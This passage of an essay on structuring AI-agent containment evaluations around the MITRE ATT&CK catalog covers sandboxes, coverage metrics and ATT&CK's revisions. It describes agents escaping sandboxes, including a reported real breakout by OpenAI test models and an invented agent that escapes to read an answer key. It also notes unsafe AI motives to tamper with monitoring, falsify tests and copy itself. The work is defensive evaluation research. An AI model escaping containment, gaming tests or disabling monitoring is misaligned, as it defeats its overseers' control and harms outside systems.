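# Using attacker technique catalogs to structure evaluations of agent containment

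## Agents, containment and the case for testing from a catalog

A technique catalog is an organized list of the methods attackers use when they break into computer systems. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains and which security teams use to describe intrusions and plan defenses. Some AI models now operate computers by themselves, within technical limits that their developers set. People who test these models have to decide what to try in order to find out whether the limits hold. An existing catalog is an obvious place to look for tests and might solve this problem, but the approach depends on many assumptions.

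### Agents, sandboxes and containment

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. If someone wants last quarter's sales figures turned into a slide presentation, a plain chatbot can only explain how to do it, while an agent would find the spreadsheet, write a small program to draw the charts, look at the result and save the file. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual tools as running code, reading and writing files and reaching networks. These all help with the slides, but they would also let the agent delete the wrong folder or send the figures to a stranger.

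Developers therefore commonly run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, "like editing a PowerPoint". If the sandbox works, the agent can damage only its own copy of the presentation. OpenAI also switches off internet access for some tasks. But agents often need to install software, so the company let its models reach an internal service that supplied software packages. A flaw in such a service could let an agent out of the sandbox. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI models under test broke out and attacked a real company in July 2026.

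Containment is the wider term for all the technical limits that keep an agent inside the systems, data and network access its operator gave it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) counts sandboxes, file restrictions and rules about outgoing network traffic among these limits, and notes that they determine what an agent can reach even if it oversteps its permissions. With containment, the slide agent cannot open the payroll folder, even if it ignores or misreads the operator's instruction to leave the folder alone.

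Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, make the same distinction between "inner protections", which work through the model's trained behavior, and "outer protections", which are built into its surroundings. They argue that tests of hacking skill rely almost entirely on inner protections, trusting the agent to attack the intended target and leave the test equipment alone. In their invented example, an agent assigned to find flaws in some programs escapes its sandbox, reads the answer key and scores full marks without analyzing anything, which may be easier than doing the task. They conclude that evaluators must keep testing the outer protections against the agents they are supposed to contain.

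A containment evaluation tests whether an agent can cross its limits, or whether it does so without being told to. These two questions need different experiments. To learn whether an agent that makes slides can get out of its sandbox, an evaluator puts a file outside the sandbox and tells the agent to fetch it. If the agent succeeds, that is elicited circumvention, which means crossing a limit because someone told the agent to try. To learn whether the agent crosses limits of its own accord, the evaluator asks only for the slides and places a limit in the way, for example by putting the figures in a folder the agent is not allowed to open. If the agent crosses that limit, that is unprompted circumvention.

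The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of the first kind, SandboxEscapeBench, with colleagues at Oxford. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that the sandbox under test sits inside a second, hardened one, so an agent that gets out still can't reach real systems. The agent starts with command-line access and the explicit objective of escaping. It succeeds if it reads a file outside the inner sandbox.

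### An early statement of the problem

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) made the case for containment before today's AI agents existed. It considers a hypothetical AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The paper argues that developers will probably not make such a system safe at the first attempt, so they will have to study unsafe versions. An unsafe version may have reasons to falsify its tests, tamper with the monitoring, acquire more computing resources or copy itself elsewhere. Developers cannot trust the test results unless barriers prevent these actions, and the paper calls these barriers containment. It presents containment as a tool for making testing possible while researchers work on more durable kinds of safety, not as a permanent way to control an advanced AI.

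The argument relies on a theory that advanced AIs will pursue self-preservation and resources whatever their original goals. Babcock and colleagues allowed that the theory might be false, but thought it could still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem is. Their practical observations do not depend on it. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. None of the ready-made tools was designed to contain an AI. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough, because that does not protect the monitoring or the integrity of the tests.

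They divided the problem into seven parts: modeling the threat, trading security against convenience, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, allowing for human error and manipulation, setting tripwires that shut the system down, and keeping one broken component from bringing down the rest. They made the division this broad so as "not to have any blind spots". They also graded containment by how much it burdens the researcher. "Heavy" containment might let the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions. "Light" containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, and the slide agent's sandbox roughly fits this category.

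The guidelines lacked a way to measure whether a given container holds a given AI. As late as 2026, Marchand and colleagues wrote that no earlier benchmark had systematically evaluated escape from containers, the lightweight sandboxes in which much agent software runs.

### What a catalog contains

ATT&CK sorts intruders' behavior into levels, and a routine office task shows how they fit together. Technicians often look up a computer's network settings to find out why someone's email has stopped working, and an intruder new to the machine may do the same.

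The intruder's immediate goal is to learn about the surroundings. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls such a goal a tactic, the "why" of an action, and this tactic is named Discovery. A technique is a general way of reaching the goal, the "how". System Network Configuration Discovery, which means looking up network settings, is one of several dozen techniques under Discovery. A sub-technique is narrower, and this technique has two: checking whether the machine can reach the internet, and looking for information about Wi-Fi networks. A procedure is one specific way somebody has carried out a technique or sub-technique. For the internet check, MITRE's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2021) gives 26 examples from real intrusions. The hacking group HAFNIUM tried to contact Google's website from a machine it had compromised, and the malicious program QakBot can measure an infected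 machine's download speed.

The levels do not form a strict hierarchy. MITRE points out that a single procedure can combine several techniques. An intruder who runs one script, for example, may do three or four things with it. Some entries are also not attacks in themselves. MITRE notes that preventive measures cannot easily stop the internet check, since it abuses ordinary features of the system. The full list for company networks and cloud systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

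Endpoint detection software watches individual computers for signs of an intruder. To detect an intruder looking up a computer's network settings, MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of System Network Configuration Discovery* (2025) proposes watching for the built-in commands that display them, especially when an unexpected user runs one or several are run close together. ATT&CK came out of research on this kind of detection, where attackers and defenders used it as a shared vocabulary for exercises against each other.

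### Why an evaluator would want one

An evaluator without a catalog has to make up the list of tests, probably from recent incidents and whatever attacks the team knows how to build. Even if the list is excellent, nobody, including its author, can see what is missing, because there is nothing to compare it with.

This had already happened with tests of AI hacking skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, described such tests as "often ad-hoc" and proposed arranging them by the stages of an attack, using ATT&CK and a similar scheme, the Cyberattack Chain. This arrangement showed that evaluators had paid much attention to exploiting software flaws and rather little to scouting a target, avoiding detection or keeping a foothold, although the models showed significant potential in those areas too.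 An evaluator looking at any one test would have had no reason to notice the imbalance, but it is easy to see in a table with a row for each stage.

Research on defenses has gaps of the same kind. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on the security of programming agents into 17 categories and compared them. One paper found that agents take harmless actions nobody asked for at rates of up to 17.1 percent. None of the papers on permissions and access control dealt with that behavior, though restricting it seems to fall within their scope. Two other groups of researchers were studying what Rashidi regards as the same flaw, in which a program checks that something is safe and acts on the answer after it has gone out of date, but they had no common vocabulary for it. Rashidi's categories describe papers and put each paper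 in only one of them, so some of the gaps may depend on how the papers were sorted, though finding the gaps required sorting them in some way.

A shared list would also help laboratories compare results. If two laboratories each report 100 escape attempts and five successes, but one mostly tried to exploit configuration mistakes and the other mostly flaws deep in the operating system, the matching figures don't show which sandbox is stronger or which agent is more capable. Real results are also hard to compare. Rashidi found that designers of isolation systems test them against attackers but almost never against one another on a common benchmark. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the strongest evidence for containment comes from bounded settings and gives less assurance outside them.

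Even the word "sandbox" is a source of confusion, since researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that evaluators describe every such environment by the same eight components:

- the system under test;
- the model of its surroundings;
- the boundary;
- the inputs that the tester controls;
- the measurements;
- the means of intervening;
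- the evidence kept afterwards;
- the risk that remains.

They add a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it depends on. By that standard, a common catalog would provide only part of the evidence needed. Readers could use it to see which kinds of attempt each laboratory made, but the laboratories would still have to describe the boundary the agent faced.

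ATT&CK is practical because it already exists, it is free, and MITRE updates it twice a year. The people who defend company networks also know its terms, and MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language. Security teams may therefore know how to act on evaluation results reported in those terms.

### The argument in five premises

The case so far is for using a catalog as a checklist and a vocabulary. Someone might go further and infer that if an agent stays inside its sandbox throughout a test with high coverage, the sandbox will also hold it in ordinary use. Coverage means the share of a catalog's entries that a test addresses, under a stated rule for what counts. The five premises below are a reconstruction of the argument for that inference. None of the works named so far sets it out in this form, but anyone who draws the inference has to believe something close to all five.

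1. The catalog lists the behaviors that matter. For the slide agent, these are the actions that could take it to files, machines or networks outside its sandbox. They have to appear among the entries, and in enough detail for an evaluator to build a test from them.

2. Testing an entry tells the evaluator about the untested ways of performing it. The internet check alone has 26 recorded procedures, and a test will usually try one or two. To mark the entry as covered is to assume that the result carries over to the others, including procedures that nobody has recorded.

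3. Entries written for human intruders describe AI agents too. MITRE gathers its examples from people who broke into networks that belonged to someone else, and from the malicious software they used. The agent starts inside, with tools that its operator handed over. On this premise the same entry picks out the same action in both cases, and the action matters for both.

4. What an agent does when told to escape tells the evaluator what it does unprompted. A test like AISI's orders the agent to get out. The person waiting for the slides wants to know whether the agent will go around a limit because the limit is holding up the slides. Results on elicited circumvention can answer that only if the two behaviors are connected in some known way.

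5. What the catalog omits is small or can be bounded. Full coverage would be 100 percent of the catalog, which is a different thing from 100 percent of what an agent might do. The chance of an escape is at most the chance of one by a listed technique plus the chance of one by an unlisted technique. A test built from the catalog estimates the first of these, and the evaluator needs some other ground for believing that the second is low.

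## What the MITRE catalog records and how a technique gets in

The argument's first premise is that the catalog lists the behaviors that matter. MITRE created ATT&CK to get better at detecting intruders already inside a company's network, not to list everything an attacker could do to a computer. That purpose still shapes which behaviors MITRE includes and how finely it divides them.

### From a network exercise to a public catalog

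In 2010 MITRE opened a research environment, the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), on a working part of its corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) describes how one team there imitated known hacking groups while another looked for traces of them in the monitoring data. The researchers assumed that an attacker would get in and judged their progress by how well they detected the documented behavior of real attackers. Both teams needed a list of that behavior, the attackers to plan their scenarios and the defenders to measure their progress. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows machines, and published ATT&CK in May 2015.

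MITRE extended the catalog to Mac and Linux in 2017 and to cloud services in 2019, and it built separate catalogs for mobile phones and industrial control systems. The main catalog, called Enterprise, has grown over time.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9 | 96 | none | Strom and colleagues |
| October 2025 (v18) | 14 | 216 | 475 | MITRE |
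| April 2026 (v19) | 15 | 222 | 475 | MITRE |
| October 2026 (v20) | 15 | 227 | 479 | MITRE |

MITRE reorganized the catalog in 2020, which the technique column doesn't show. The catalog already had 219 techniques by April 2018, according to the first edition of the paper by Strom and colleagues, nearly as many as in October 2026. Some were very broad, and others described one narrow behavior. The reorganization added sub-techniques as a lower level, partly to make the number of techniques manageable again. The number of techniques has therefore hardly grown in eight years, but the total including sub-techniques has more than tripled.

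The tactics have changed too, although Strom and colleagues expected them to stay fairly constant because attackers' goals rarely change. MITRE at first treated gathering data and carrying it out of the network as one goal, Exfiltration. It later made Collection a separate tactic because the two steps can happen at different times and defenders can catch them in different places.

The catalog had a larger gap until 2019. Its early tactics described an intruder stealing information, and none covered destroying data or disabling systems. MITRE added the Impact tactic after a rise in ransomware, disk wiping and manipulated financial transactions. An evaluator who had written a test for every tactic in 2018 would have had no test for an agent that destroys the files it can reach. Premise 1 was false of the catalog at that time, and the evaluator could not have learned this from the catalog itself.

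ATT&CK is deliberately not an exhaustive list of the ways to attack software. For such a list, Strom and colleagues refer readers to two other MITRE projects. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of programming flaw, and Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists patterns of attack. This matters for containment because a sandbox is itself software, and Babcock and colleagues had found critical flaws in every major sandboxing product they checked. An evaluator can learn from ATT&CK that attackers exploit vulnerabilities, but needs another source to learn what kinds of vulnerability a sandbox might have.

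### The attacker's point of view

One of the three ideas that guide MITRE's decisions about the catalog's contents is that entries take the attacker's point of view. ATT&CK starts with what an attacker is trying to achieve and the actions that serve it, whereas many other security models start with what a defender wants, such as keeping information confidential, or score software flaws by severity. Strom and colleagues argue that this helps an analyst who receives an alert with no context, since the analyst can ask what the attacker might have wanted and what would probably come next.

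The same action can therefore belong to different entries, depending on its purpose. If an intruder deletes a file to remove traces of the break-in, MITRE files the action under File Deletion, which belonged to the Defense Evasion tactic when the paper appeared. If the intruder deletes it to hurt the owner, the action is Data Destruction, under Impact, even though the command may be identical. Anyone who sorts test results by ATT&CK entry therefore has to judge why something happened as well as what happened.

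### Evidence of real use

MITRE also wants evidence that attackers use a technique or are likely to. Most of the material comes from public reports on organized hacking groups, but MITRE also uses conference talks, blogs, social media posts, code repositories and malware samples. It tries to exclude theoretical techniques that are too difficult or not useful enough for attackers to try. A list built largely from theory rather than incidents would not count as ATT&CK, even if its makers followed the same method.

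Real use comes in degrees, and Strom and colleagues distinguish four grades of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe attackers using the behavior.
- Reported, non-public: the public knows that the technique exists, but only private sources show attackers using it.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial, often because the people who hold better evidence cannot share it.
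- Unreported: no source, public or private, shows any attacker using it. The technique may come from published research by red teams, the specialists who attack a network in order to test it.

MITRE uses its discretion with the two weaker grades. For an underreported technique, it considers how credible the source is, and for an unreported one, how useful it would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it. It makes sense to admit some unreported techniques because attackers have copied published research before.

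The word "observed" is therefore slightly too strong for the catalog as a whole, since some entries may describe things that no known intruder has done. The catalog's larger error is probably omitting techniques that intruders have used. Strom and colleagues write that companies and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover, and an undiscovered incident cannot supply an entry. An evaluator has fair reason to test a technique that is in ATT&CK but learns much less from a technique's absence, because attackers may not use it, or may use it where nobody noticed or published the incident.

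Public reports describe fewer intrusions on Linux and Mac machines than on Windows, so MITRE sometimes accepts evidence there that it cannot tie to a particular hacking group. Much agent software runs in containers, which are largely a Linux technology. The part of the catalog closest to an agent's sandbox therefore rests on fewer reported incidents than the Windows part, where ATT&CK began.

The catalog's contents also depend on who contributes. MITRE credits about 60 contributors for the April 2026 release, including employees of banks, security vendors and government agencies, as well as Blake Strom, the design paper's lead author, who now works at Microsoft. These people see what intruders do to organizations, so they are well equipped to correct an entry about stolen passwords, for example, but they have fewer chances to see what happens inside an AI laboratory's test environment.

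### A middle level of detail

The remaining idea is how general an entry should be. High-level models of an attack, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, divide it into a few phases. They are useful for explaining an intrusion to a manager, but a defender cannot learn from them which actions to look for. At the other extreme, each entry in an exploit database describes how to attack one flaw in one program, often with working code. There are too many entries to plan a defense around, and they don't cover why an attacker would want to use the flaw or what the attacker would do next.

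MITRE aims for a level between the two. A technique should be specific enough that a defender can connect it to a data source or a countermeasure, and general enough to survive a change of software. This makes a test easier to plan, because the evaluator works from a few hundred headings instead of many thousands of flaws. But premise 1 can then be only partly true, because it requires enough detail to build a test from. An entry at this level usually names a kind of action and leaves the evaluator to choose the program, the flaw and the environment.

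### Where one technique ends and the next begins

When someone proposes a new behavior, MITRE can create a technique for it, add a sub-technique under an existing one, or broaden an existing entry to include it. Reviewers compare it with similar techniques by purpose, method, users, technical requirements, and how defenders would detect and prevent it. They also consider whether defenders would think of it as separate. Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science" and work through two cases.

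SQL injection is an attack on a website that passes visitors' input to a database without checking it properly. An attacker can enter database commands where the site expects, for example, a name, and the database may run them. MITRE decided not to give SQL injection its own entry, although the flaw is very common and automated tools exist for exploiting it. Attackers were known to use it to get into a network from outside, but there was little good data on its use within networks. Defenders also find its many variants in the same logs and prevent them with the same careful programming. MITRE therefore included it as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers attacks on any program that outsiders can reach.

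In Process Injection, an attacker runs malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running, so that the activity seems to belong to that program. Many groups used the technique, its core behavior differed from related methods, and its variants differed enough from one another that MITRE recommended making them sub-techniques. MITRE's 2026 list includes at least nine sub-techniques of Process Injection.

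Both decisions make sense for network defenders. But an evaluator who wrote one test per entry would try Process Injection at least nine times and might never try SQL injection, which MITRE calls a predominant vulnerability. The number of entries reflects how many distinctions are useful to defenders, not how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. An evaluator of containment may need other distinctions, such as which barrier failed. Two escapes through different parts of a sandbox could fall under one entry if a company's monitoring would detect them the same way.

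Even when the catalog's entries are settled, people disagree about which one applies. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which collects data on attacks from security vendors, gives the example of an intruder who logs in with a valid account and runs a program through PowerShell, a command tool in Windows. One analyst might record the use of PowerShell and another the use of a valid account. The Center suggests recording every technique that applies, which reduces the disagreement but means a single action can count as evidence for several entries.

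### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

MITRE's largest recent revision was to the tactic for avoiding defenses, which an evaluator of containment might look at first. The older definition, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, covered whatever attackers do to avoid detection throughout an intrusion, including disguising malicious files and uninstalling security software. MITRE also listed techniques from other tactics there if they had the side benefit of getting around defenses.

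This made Defense Evasion an odd member of the list, because intruders usually want to avoid detection while pursuing most of the other goals, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine. Cat Self of MITRE made roughly this case at the organization's conference in October 2025, arguing that evasion runs through the whole attack and so is not a proper tactic, according to *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, an account of the talk by the security vendor D3 Security. In a later post, *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), the vendor called Defense Evasion the framework's "most bloated tactic".

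The old tactic also combined two problems that defenders handle differently. If an intruder gives a malicious program the name of a genuine one, working security software registers the program but doesn't identify it as malicious. If the intruder switches the security software off, there may be nothing to see. D3 Security explains that analysts find the disguised program by comparing many ordinary-looking events and searching for the one that doesn't fit. To catch the sabotage, they have to notice that expected signals have stopped arriving, then isolate and check the affected control at once. D3 thinks most security teams have invested little in noticing missing signals.

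Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE defines Stealth as concealment that leaves defensive systems intact. The attacker blends in with normal activity or produces fewer signals, for example by disguising files or using misleading names. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with security controls and monitoring that makes them less effective or less trustworthy, such as turning off security tools, changing firewall rules or clearing system logs.

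Most of the old techniques moved to one of the two. A few went to other tactics, such as Privilege Escalation (gaining higher-level permissions). MITRE also dissolved a technique called Impair Defenses, which had ranged from interfering with firewalls and antivirus programs to stopping a computer from shutting down or installing updates. MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers.

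### Techniques on both sides of the line

The boundary between Stealth and Defense Impairment depends on the attacker's intent, and an attacker can intend both. According to D3 Security, MITRE assigned some techniques to both tactics for that reason, and D3 advises analysts to use the split to help sort alerts, not as a hard partition. Such double entries are not easy to find on MITRE's own pages. None of the 17 Stealth techniques listed alphabetically from Access Token Manipulation to Process Injection also appears under Defense Impairment.

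MITRE's descriptions of two techniques overlap. In Exploitation for Stealth, attackers use software flaws to avoid detection, and its counterpart is Exploitation for Defense Impairment. MITRE's description of the Stealth version includes suppressing logging, but Stealth is defined at the top of the same page as not compromising the data that monitoring relies on. An attack that uses a flaw to stop a log could reasonably go under either technique.

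The catalog also splits tampering with records of an intruder's activity between Stealth and Defense Impairment. Clearing the history that computers often keep of a user's typed commands is Stealth, while preventing the computer from recording it is Defense Impairment. Clearing the general system logs is also Defense Impairment, although it too removes a record after the event. MITRE may treat the logs differently because defenders depend on them for monitoring, whereas a command history is more of a by-product. For an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent hid what it did, the three cases are closely related, but a test list organized by tactic would separate them.

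### What the split did to existing tests

D3 Security points out that no attacker changed behavior on April 28, the day MITRE released its new entry *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026). MITRE created the entry on April 14, 2026, but its recorded examples include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, so the behavior was already more than ten years old when the entry was released.

Work that relied on the old categories still had to change. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes the changes for users of the company's security software. Elastic updated the detection rules it supplies, but customers had to reassign their own rules by hand, deciding whether each one concerned hiding from a control or disabling one. MITRE also reused Defense Evasion's identifier for Stealth. Elastic's alerts keep their original labels, so a search for that identifier can return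 old alerts about both kinds of behavior and new alerts about only one. A chart of those alerts could therefore show a drop in April 2026 caused only by the change in labels.

A containment evaluation's coverage would also change when the catalog changed. Suppose an evaluator had one test for each of the 14 tactics in October 2025, and the Defense Evasion test checked whether an agent disguised its files. The tests would cover all 14 tactics. After MITRE split Defense Evasion in two, they would cover 14 of 15, or 93 percent, even though the agent, the sandbox and the results were the same.

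The lower figure reflects a gap in testing. Nobody had tested whether the agent would switch off its monitoring, even when the score was 100 percent. The old category hid this gap by counting a test of disguise as a test of sabotage, and the new categories reveal it. D3 expects them to reveal similar gaps in companies' coverage charts and suspects that MITRE intended this. The revision is an improvement, but it also gives reason to doubt earlier scores, since a later revision may expose another pair of behaviors that should never have shared a category.

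MITRE makes the changes fairly easy to trace. It gives every entry a version number, keeps old releases and publishes detailed lists of what moved. If evaluators name the release behind each score, readers can tell whether two laboratories used the same list. To reassign an old result, an evaluator also needs a record of what the test asked for and what the agent did. Without that record, the evaluator can't tell whether a pass on Defense Evasion belongs under Stealth or Defense Impairment, even with MITRE's list of changes.

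## What coverage of a catalog measures

Premise 2 is that an evaluator who tests one way of performing a technique learns about the other ways. Buyers and sellers of endpoint detection software have relied on a similar assumption for years. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. It also cites a 2020 survey in which 57 percent of security professionals used the catalog to judge products they had already installed. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

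### Recorded, detected, blocked or tested

A company that claims to cover a technique may mean any of four things. For the command that shows a computer's network settings, the company may:

- keep a record each time somebody runs the command;
- raise an alert each time;
- stop the command from running;
- have run the command itself, as a test, and noted how its defenses responded.

Strom and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case. Technicians run the command so often that an alert each time would be excessive, so a log that someone can consult later may be enough coverage. Strom and colleagues take a similar view of logins with valid accounts, which happen all day and rarely mean anything without context. A rarer action might deserve an alert. A company that makes these choices sensibly will only log some techniques and alert on others, so a single percentage combines different kinds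 of coverage. Strom and colleagues leave each organization to decide what counts as coverage, including whether a technique needs one detection method or two or three.

Even for a single technique, testers need to measure recording and detection separately. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises them to measure first how much of a behavior appears in the recorded data, and then how much of the recorded behavior the software detects. Suppose testers perform 100 actions, the computers record 60 of them, and the software detects 45. The software has caught three quarters of the recorded actions but less than half of all the actions. Better detection could catch at most 15 of the 55 missed actions, and catching the other 40 would require better recording. The guide also points out that software can log and detect an action without an analyst hearing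 about it.

In a containment evaluation, covering an entry usually means that the evaluator ran a test for it. This is the fourth meaning of coverage, and it reveals the least about the defense. If an agent escapes its sandbox in every test, every tested entry still counts as covered. The score measures how much of the catalog the evaluator tested, so readers also need the test results.

### MITRE's warning

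MITRE has never recommended aiming for 100 percent coverage. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique "unrealistic" and write that the catalog is not a checklist of things to address. One reason, given above, is that many listed behaviors are too ordinary to justify an alert. The other, which bears directly on premise 2, is that a technique may have many procedures, attackers keep changing them, and nobody can know them all in advance. For example, a company that records one command for showing network settings may miss an intruder who gets the same details through PowerShell. Strom and colleagues therefore think full coverage of even one technique is unrealistic, and expect anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures they cover.

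*The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the market research firm Forrester, goes further and argues that detecting one instance of a technique does not indicate performance against any other variation. That is probably too strong. Strom and colleagues note that some ways of detecting a behavior depend on an individual procedure, but others span several procedures or the whole technique.

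Sandboxes vary in the same way. If a sandbox has no outside connection, all 26 recorded procedures for the internet check should fail for the same reason, so an evaluator who tests one can infer a good deal about the other 25. If the sandbox only blocks a list of websites, the evaluator can infer little about other sites from a failed attempt to reach one. Premise 2 can therefore be true of some limits and not others, and an evaluator who wants to rely on it has to know why an attempt failed.

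### Counting the rules in four collections

Endpoint detection software works largely through rules. A rule is a stored search over the records a computer produces, such as records of the programs it starts, and a match raises an alert. Vendors label most of their rules with ATT&CK techniques, so an outsider who can read the rules can calculate coverage.

In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues copied the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. They chose these partly because most leading vendors hide their rules even from customers. They counted each of the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK as covered if at least one rule carried its label. They ignored sub-techniques, which the vendors seldom used as labels. The last column below includes only the rules that their makers scored "high" or above.

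| Rule collection | Labeled rules | Techniques covered, of 191 | Coverage | Coverage by high-scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (criticality) |

Splunk's coverage ranges from 25 to 100 percent, depending on what is counted. Its rules carried labels for 100 of the 191 techniques, or 52 percent. Splunk also gives each rule a risk score, which combines the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that an alert is genuine. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage falls to 25 percent, or about 48 techniques. If one counts tactics instead of techniques, the full set of rules covers all 14, and the high-risk rules alone cover 13.

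Many rules with low risk scores match ordinary work. One Splunk rule matches any use of two common download tools. Splunk gives it a risk score of 1 out of 100, but the rule counts toward coverage as much as any other. A programming agent that installs software packages could trigger it repeatedly.

Whether coverage halves depends on the product, the score and the cutoff. Virkud and colleagues took their cutoffs from a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and the scores are the vendors' own judgments. Elastic's coverage fell about as far as Splunk's. Carbon Black has no risk score, so the researchers used severity instead, and its coverage fell only from 55 to 46 percent. Splunk's coverage also fell only to 46 percent when they used its confidence score, which leaves out potential damage.

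The coverage score also counts a technique the same whether a product has one rule for it or many. In each product, roughly a tenth of the techniques had exactly one rule. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs.

The results for Defense Evasion, which MITRE has since split into two tactics, are the most relevant to a containment evaluator. The tactic had 42 techniques in version 11. All three commercial products had rules for 20 of them (48 percent), and at least one product had rules for 32 (76 percent). Coverage of the 12 techniques in between depended on which products a company had bought. None of the products had a labeled rule for the remaining 10.

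Rules were scarcer for Exfiltration, the tactic of carrying data out of a network. Only one of its nine techniques had a rule in all three products, and five had no rule in any of them. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) nevertheless rates detection coverage of Exfiltration as "Strong", with the highest score of all 14 tactics. That study uses a later version of the catalog and includes only the techniques relevant to healthcare. It also measures coverage differently, as the average number of data sources that could show a technique in use. Data that would reveal a theft may be plentiful even where vendors have written few rules to search it. The same study finds Sigma rules for 29 percent of the 42 techniques it ranks as most urgent, and ready-made tests for 43 percent of them in Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. Sigma's score is 79 percent in another study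 because that study counted a different set of entries.

### The techniques without a rule

Of the 191 techniques, 53 (28 percent) had no coverage from any commercial product in the study. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each of these 53 and agreed on one or more likely reasons why it was not covered.

For 21 of the techniques, the suggested detection methods do not work well, as MITRE acknowledges for 14 of them. For example, attackers sometimes program malicious software to run only on the machine they are targeting. A defender could watch for programs that gather information about the computer, but most alerts would be false because so many harmless programs do the same. Another 13 techniques involve infrastructure other than the computers that endpoint software watches, and eight happen on other people's platforms, as when an attacker reads a company's social media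 pages. Nine depend on which applications a customer uses, and for nine more MITRE's advice is too vague to turn into a rule. The other reasons cover a few techniques each, such as those involving hardware or USB sticks, and the researchers found no explanation for two techniques.

These reasons are inferences from MITRE's text, and the vendors might have given others. But all three vendors left large parts of the catalog uncovered despite a financial motive to raise their scores, and they tended to concentrate on the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues conclude that much of ATT&CK is unsuitable for endpoint rules, and that a vendor pursuing full coverage might have to write worse rules.

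An evaluator of containment would face a similar problem because some techniques can't occur in a given sandbox. A test written only to cover one of these would raise the score without improving the evaluation. If the evaluator instead excludes them from the total, the percentage rises without any new tests, so two laboratories can compare scores only if both publish their exclusions.

### One threat, several labels

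All of these percentages depend on a label meaning the same thing wherever it appears. Virkud and colleagues checked this by searching the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware, hacking groups or software flaws. They found 37 threats named in at least two of the commercial products, and compared the techniques assigned to each threat across those products.

For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on one of the 37. Across all 37, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5 percent. For the hacking group FIN7, Splunk's rules were labeled with nine techniques, Elastic's with three and Carbon Black's with two, and all 14 were different.

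Part of this is harmless, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found rules that detect the same behavior and are filed under different techniques. Splunk's documentation for one rule includes a sample event from Meterpreter, a tool that attackers use to control a machine. That event would set off a rule in all three products, which give it different but defensible labels. Carbon Black and Elastic file it under misuse of another user's access rights, and Splunk files it under two other techniques, one for running commands and one for altering system processes.

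In another case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules about a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, but Elastic labeled the behavior Command and Control and Splunk labeled it Exfiltration. Seeing the same activity, an analyst using Elastic would suspect that an intruder was taking control of the machine, while an analyst using Splunk would suspect data theft.

When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that the variety in labels might be a good thing. The researchers agree that it does little harm when experienced analysts use the labels to explain an incident. It does more harm to coverage scores, because two vendors can detect the same behavior and get credit for different entries. Two laboratories that ran the same escape attempt could also get credit for different entries.

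Later evidence suggests that the overlap comes partly from the catalog itself. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) examines software that assigns ATT&CK techniques to written accounts of attacks. A third of the software's wrong labels confused techniques with similar meanings, and about 79 percent of those confusions were between techniques in the same tactic. Counting by tactic would avoid most of these confusions, but such a count can reveal very little, as Splunk's 14 out of 14 shows.

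### Rules that narrow while the score stays put

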